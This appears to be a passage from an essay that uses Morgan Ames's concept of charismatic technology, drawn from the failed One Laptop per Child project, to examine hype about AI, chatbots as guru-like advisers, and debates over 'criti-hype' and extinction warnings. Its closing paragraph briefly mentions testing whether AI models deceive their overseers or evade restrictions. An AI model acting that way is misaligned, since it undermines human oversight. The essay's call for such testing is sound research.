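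Wayan Vota, who had criticized OLPC from its early days, wrote in *OLPC's Predictable Failure* (2025) that the ten-year result was no surprise, because nobody had bothered to train or support teachers properly. Peru did plan a 40-hour course for teachers, and those in the laptop schools were 35 percentage points more likely to have had some training, but their digital skills did not measurably improve. Paraguay Educa went further than a week's course and provided a trainer for every school, yet most of its teachers still gave up. Better training might have helped, but it would not have solved the laptops' battery problems.

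### How much one project can prove

OLPC is good evidence that some people keep believing in a technology after it has disappointed others. In 2011, with laptops already breaking in Paraguay, Negroponte claimed that children could teach themselves to read and code using tablets dropped from helicopters. In 2015, Ames found that people were still repeating stories of children teaching their parents to read and of villages where an XO laptop was the only source of light. But the belief was most persistent among people who neither paid for the laptops nor had to use them. Governments placed nearly all their orders in the early years, and almost none of the children Ames met cared about OLPC's vision in the first place.

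Negroponte's best defence is that OLPC succeeded indirectly, by leading to the cheap Chromebooks that many schools now use. Ames partly accepts this. She wrote in her dissertation, *From MIT to Paraguay*, that the project inspired other work on low-cost computing, and she told Young that OLPC probably did a lot to popularize the idea of one computer per student. But she added that low-power machines existed before the XO, though few people wanted them, and that Chromebooks also depended on cloud computing, which OLPC did not help build. Even if Negroponte is right, cheap laptops in schools are a much smaller achievement than ending poverty, which he had said OLPC might do.

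Reviewers mostly accepted Ames's account of the failure. In *Developing Computational Solutions With Humility*, Guzdial, who writes about computing education, said that the book had influenced him more than any other he had read in the past couple of years. McCray also admired it, but found the term "social imaginary", meaning a shared vision that defines a group, too passive for people who were engineering and selling a product. McCray also objected that Ames leaves out the Appropriate Technology movement of the 1960s and 1970s, whose members wanted cheap, easily maintained tools that suited local conditions. This omission matters more for the theory, because if some of OLPC's supporters were drawn to that older ideal, nostalgia for boyhood computers explains less of the laptop's charisma than Ames suggests.

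Ames studied OLPC because its laptop was so alluring, and the project then failed. A single project chosen this way cannot show how often charismatic technologies fail. To find that out, a researcher would need a list of technologies that had excited people, drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed.

It also can't show that charisma caused the failure, since slow hardware and a lack of money for repairs could also have made a project without charisma fail. Ames told Young that even a perfect machine could not have kept OLPC's promises. That is surely true of ending poverty, but a better laptop might still have done some good. Uruguay is a useful comparison because it bought the same laptop but had steady government funding for the project. In 2021 Ames wrote that Uruguay's was the only OLPC project still running. Money for upkeep can evidently keep such a project running, but that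 doesn't mean students learn more. An early study of 27 Uruguayan schools, cited by Cristia and colleagues, found gains in maths and language. A later study, cited by Cueto and colleagues, found that children who grew up with the laptops were no more likely to finish high school or go on to higher education.

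## Using the concept to examine hype, including hype about AI

Ames hoped that researchers and designers would apply her concept to technologies she had not studied. Her 2015 paper gives them examples to follow but no checklist. An analyst can reconstruct five questions from the way she treated the XO and earlier inventions, though she never listed them herself:

- What do people promise that the technology will do, and by when?
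- What has it done in use so far?
- Whose view of the world does the promise confirm?
- How do believers respond when results contradict the promise?
- Whose work, and which alternatives, do people overlook because of the promise?

The question about contrary evidence matters most for identifying charisma. Ames writes that pointing out OLPC's failures was "simply a method for demonstrating that charisma is indeed at play". If people still loved the laptop after those failures, they were attached to it for reasons other than its performance. The method therefore works only when the analyst knows how the technology performed.

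Ames also wants designers to examine themselves in this way. She thinks no one can work without an ideology, but that people who recognize their own can judge whether it serves their purposes and change it if it doesn't.

The paper is less consistent about whether the promises are false. Ames says she does not want to prove charisma wrong, because its "rightness or wrongness is beside the point". Yet she also calls charismatic technologies deceptive and their promises "ultimately unattainable". She had results to support this for OLPC. For a technology still in development, "unattainable" is a forecast, and showing that people find the technology charismatic does not support that forecast.

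### What Ames has said about algorithms and AI

In 2018 Ames published an editorial called "Deconstructing the algorithmic sublime". The title echoes two books that her 2015 paper relies on, Nye's *American Technological Sublime* and Mosco's *The Digital Sublime*. The "sublime" is the awe people feel before an impressive technology.

In October 2025 the University of California, Berkeley, hosted a roundtable on *The AI Con*, a book by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna that attacks AI hype. In *Notes on the Berkeley "The AI Con" Book Launch Event*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) lists Ames among six names for the event, but he doesn't give her role or report anything she said. Ames does not appear to have published a full analysis of AI as a charismatic technology, so anyone who applies the concept to AI has to go beyond her published work.

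### AI in late 2026

Negroponte gave numbers and dates for OLPC, so by 2010 anyone could see that he had missed them. Promises about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a person can, are often harder to check. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, calls them "deep hype" because they concern the transformation of civilisation at an undefined future time. People also disagree about what would count as AGI. This vagueness helps the promises survive, since promoters can change what the technology is supposed to be for. Promoters of a narrower product, such as a new kind of insulin, can do this much less easily.

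Some promises about AI are much more specific. A company's claim that its system will do a particular job by a particular year is as easy to check as Negroponte's. Belsunces Gonçalves also described AGI as technically infeasible, a judgement that is much harder to defend after the results of 2026.

One of those results came in May 2026, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. In 1946, Erdős had proposed a limit on how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (The Decoder, May 2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The result belongs fully to AI's record because the work is finished and mathematicians can check it without trusting OpenAI.

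The promise that AI will transform the whole economy needs a different test. An analyst would have to look at productivity, meaning how much the businesses that adopt AI produce for each hour of work. Spending on data centres shows how firmly investors believe the promise, but it is weak evidence of how useful AI is to those businesses.

Neither test can replace the other. A model can disprove a famous conjecture without making an insurance office more productive, and the office's low productivity wouldn't cast doubt on the proof. Weak productivity figures might not be strong evidence against the larger promise either. If Mosco is right that technologies change society only after they become mundane, early figures would look weak whether or not the promise is true. However, believers in a useless technology could say the same, so anyone who makes this argument about AI should also say when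 they expect the gains to appear.

People whose worldview AI confirms are fairly easy to find. Ames wrote that the XO appealed to its developers partly because it "promoted a social order with them at the top". Belsunces Gonçalves makes a similar argument about the technology executives and investors who promote AGI. Many of them distrust government regulation, and the prospect of AGI makes private companies seem like the rightful guardians of humanity's future.

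Ames's account explains a long attachment to a technology better than a sudden conversion. DeLong describes how Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had been cautious, giving away the core of the company's language models so that rivals could not make enough money from theirs to build competing social networks. Within two months, DeLong says, he had become one of the loudest promoters of superintelligence. Zuckerberg's basic beliefs probably did not change that quickly. He may have seen something in the models that impressed him, or feared that his competitors had.

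It is also hard to tell how believers treat contrary evidence when so much of the evidence is favourable. People who kept their faith in the XO did so despite its record, whereas someone who became more confident in AI after the Erdős result was responding reasonably to the record. Charisma would better explain why someone stayed equally confident in an economic transformation whatever the productivity figures showed. An analyst should apply the same test to sceptics, who can also hold on to a view after the facts have changed.

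The hidden work behind AI is easier to identify. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype*, a 2023 essay from an art and design school in Karlsruhe, argues that chatbots seem clever partly because of poorly protected gig workers, including some in Kenya, and everything people have written online. These people resemble the trainers and repair staff in Paraguay, whose work visitors did not see. The comparison is limited, though, because the laptops stopped being useful without constant help, whereas a proof remains correct however many people contributed to the model that found it.

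Another reason AI fits Ames's concept less neatly than the XO is that the term "AI" covers many systems that do different things and whose abilities change within months. The XO was a single machine from one organisation, and its sales had largely ended by the time Ames wrote her book. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that vague talk about AI makes these systems look like one coherent thing, which benefits the companies selling them. An analyst will therefore learn more by asking about a particular system and promise, such as whether a chatbot will improve students' reading within two years, than by asking whether AI as a whole is charismatic.

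### Chatbots as charismatic leaders

People now ask chatbots how to cope with grief or whether to leave a relationship, questions they could not ask the XO laptop. In *The Guru in Your Pocket*, Shipley (2026), a scholar of religion at Michigan State University, separately compares chatbots to Weber's charismatic leaders. Shipley cites research by the Pew Research Center in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, reported using chatbots for emotional support or advice.

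A chatbot replies almost immediately, adapts to the user's circumstances and can draw on earlier requests. It also gives authoritative-sounding answers to questions that have no objectively correct answer, such as what a person's suffering means. Shipley argues that, over time, some users may come to see it as an unusually perceptive guide. Unlike a religious leader's followers, who recognize the leader together, each chatbot user comes to this view alone. On GitaGPT, for example, avatars of the Hindu god Krishna give each person guidance based on the Bhagavad Gita.

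A chatbot can at least tell people what to do, which partly answers the objection that a machine cannot lead anyone. But the followers Weber described felt a duty to obey, while someone who dislikes a chatbot's advice can ignore it or ask again. The Pew figures include everyone who sought support or advice, regardless of how much they trusted the answer. Shipley acknowledges that most users do not consider the experience religious.

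Shipley's kind of charisma also differs from Ames's because it comes from what the chatbot does during a conversation, while the XO's came from what people promised it would do. Either kind can affect someone without the other. For example, an investor can believe in AGI without ever having confided in a chatbot.

### Objections to explaining AI as hype

DeLong left the Berkeley roundtable frustrated. He agreed that the AI boom was "ludicrous and delusional", but thought the panel had explained only what AI was not. He recalled one reference to "stochastic parrots", a phrase for language models that Bender and her coauthors made famous in 2021, and two to "synthetic text extrusion machines". In his view, a sceptic's most important task is to explain what AI is. Without that explanation, it is a mystery why many people with good judgement in daily life expect to build a digital god within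 the decade, or why others have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to AI.

DeLong's own tentative answer compared a language model to PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages. PageRank finds the link that a typical internet user would make, and the model similarly finds the next word that such a user would write. Anyone who accepts this description now has to explain how a model disproved Erdős's conjecture, which typical internet users had not done.

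Ames's study of OLPC largely does what DeLong asks, because she reports in detail how the XO laptop's screen, network and software performed. A similar study of AI would have to be just as specific about what the models can do. It would probably find that performance explains much more of the enthusiasm for AI than it did for the XO.

Another objection is that critics worry too much about whether hype is accurate. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes a definition of hype as "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance", and argues that describing AI in human terms helps produce these misperceptions. OLPC did something similar with the design of its XO laptop, whose two antennae looked like ears and whose logo, turned on its side, looked like a child with outstretched arms. If misperception is the problem, the obvious remedy is to teach people how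 the technology works.

Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, reject both the diagnosis and the remedy. They argue that hype is harmful because it helps the AI industry gain power and resources, spreads AI rapidly into many sectors and leaves the public with little say over AI's direction. They recommend "contestation", which means undermining the legitimacy of those who spread the hype and building enough collective power to pursue alternatives. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, also criticize those who call AI a bubble or a con, a description they consider "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is happening.

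Ames shares this concern about power, but her remedy, recognizing one's own ideology, is closer to the education that Chowdhary and colleagues find insufficient. Their argument is also stronger if the technology succeeds, because it does not depend on anyone being disappointed. If AI did everything its makers promised, the companies that owned it might become even more powerful.

Accuracy still matters to their argument. A hospital might adopt an AI system because of the hype or because the system makes better diagnoses. Patients have good reason to resist in the first case and much less in the second, and they can find out which only by testing the system.

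Pollock and Williams, who study innovation at the University of Edinburgh, want researchers to examine what hype does before deciding whether it is good or bad. In their book *After Hype*, they argue that companies have learned to manage hype since the dotcom boom of the late 1990s. Analyst firms such as Gartner now rank companies and plot technologies on a "hype cycle", and these rankings influence which products businesses buy. The financial start-up Juvo attracted little interest when it promised a digital financial identity to people poorly served by banks. After it described the same idea as "financial identity as a service", which suited the analysts' categories, it prospered and won a partnership with Mastercard.

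When extraordinary claims about generative AI spread in 2024, analyst firms soon divided the field into smaller areas, such as autonomous coding, and gave each its own adoption curve. Pollock and Williams say companies that engaged with these forecasts early were better placed to find partners and anticipate regulation than companies that dismissed them as buzz.

This is a useful correction to Ames, because it shows that hype can influence people who don't find a technology charismatic. A manager may feel no awe for an AI product but buy it because it ranks highly or because competitors have bought it. Judging a technology too early can also be a mistake, but at some point a school or hospital has to decide whether to buy it, and studying the hype will not show whether the product works.

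Explaining why people believe a promise does not show that the promise is false. Ames traced the developers' faith in the XO to their own childhoods, but they could still have been right about the laptop. Finding out what the laptops did for children took fieldwork in Paraguay and randomized trials in Peru. Similarly, even if an analyst showed that executives believe in AGI because it flatters them, AGI might still arrive when they predict.

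### Warnings of extinction and "criti-hype"

In a footnote to the 2015 paper, Ames mentions a small group who denounced the locomotive as a "device of Satan" because of its unholy speed. She leaves dystopian views of technology aside, but says that they share the same underlying ideologies as utopian ones, with fear in place of hope. Both the locomotive's enthusiasts and its religious critics thought that it had extraordinary power over human life.

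Critics of AI hype make a similar charge against people who warn that AI could cause human extinction. They often use the word "criti-hype", which means criticism that accepts and inflates the claims of the people it criticizes. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, credits the term to Lee Vinsel, a technology scholar at Virginia Tech, and connects it with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint about Meta's supposed "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Meta's advertising can control minds repeats the overblown claim that attracts Meta's investors. VICE's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied the idea to AI, describing predictions of ruin as "what people tell you when they're selling something".

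The UMBAU essay made the same criticism of a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 27,000 people had signed it, including Elon Musk. The essay argued that the prospect of an AI takeover is more exciting than struggles over housing or a living wage, and so draws attention away from them. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* adds that AI companies fuel much of the panic, which distracts the public from present harms and strengthens the companies' influence over regulation.

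According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel made a broader complaint in 2024, writing that many critical researchers study the latest hyped technology, which hardly anyone uses yet, while neglecting the causes of the harms they say they care about. This is a fair criticism of how researchers spend their time, but it does not show that a given warning is mistaken.

Companies may well benefit from making their products sound dangerously powerful. But many of the letter's signatories were university researchers, and a pause would have been an unlikely way to sell more AI. The UMBAU essay points out that technology companies also fund research by AI's critics, so judging claims by who benefits from them would discredit both sides.

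Ames's footnote also fits the letter poorly. The signatories were asking people to choose a different path, so they were not technological determinists. They shared the enthusiasts' belief that AI could become extremely powerful, but both groups may have believed this because it is true.

The UMBAU essay went beyond motive by calling the letter's central claim nonsense, on the grounds that ChatGPT was only a text generator and no step towards AGI. This was the right kind of argument, since it concerned what the technology could do, but it is less convincing now. Extinction warnings should be tested just as promises of abundance should. Researchers can test whether models deceive the people overseeing them, evade restrictions or gain dangerous abilities, and whether safeguards stop them. The results would strengthen or weaken the warnings regardless of who issued them or what they had to sell.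 Evidence of harm to workers today would not settle whether the warnings are right, because AI could be used to exploit people now and still become more dangerous later.
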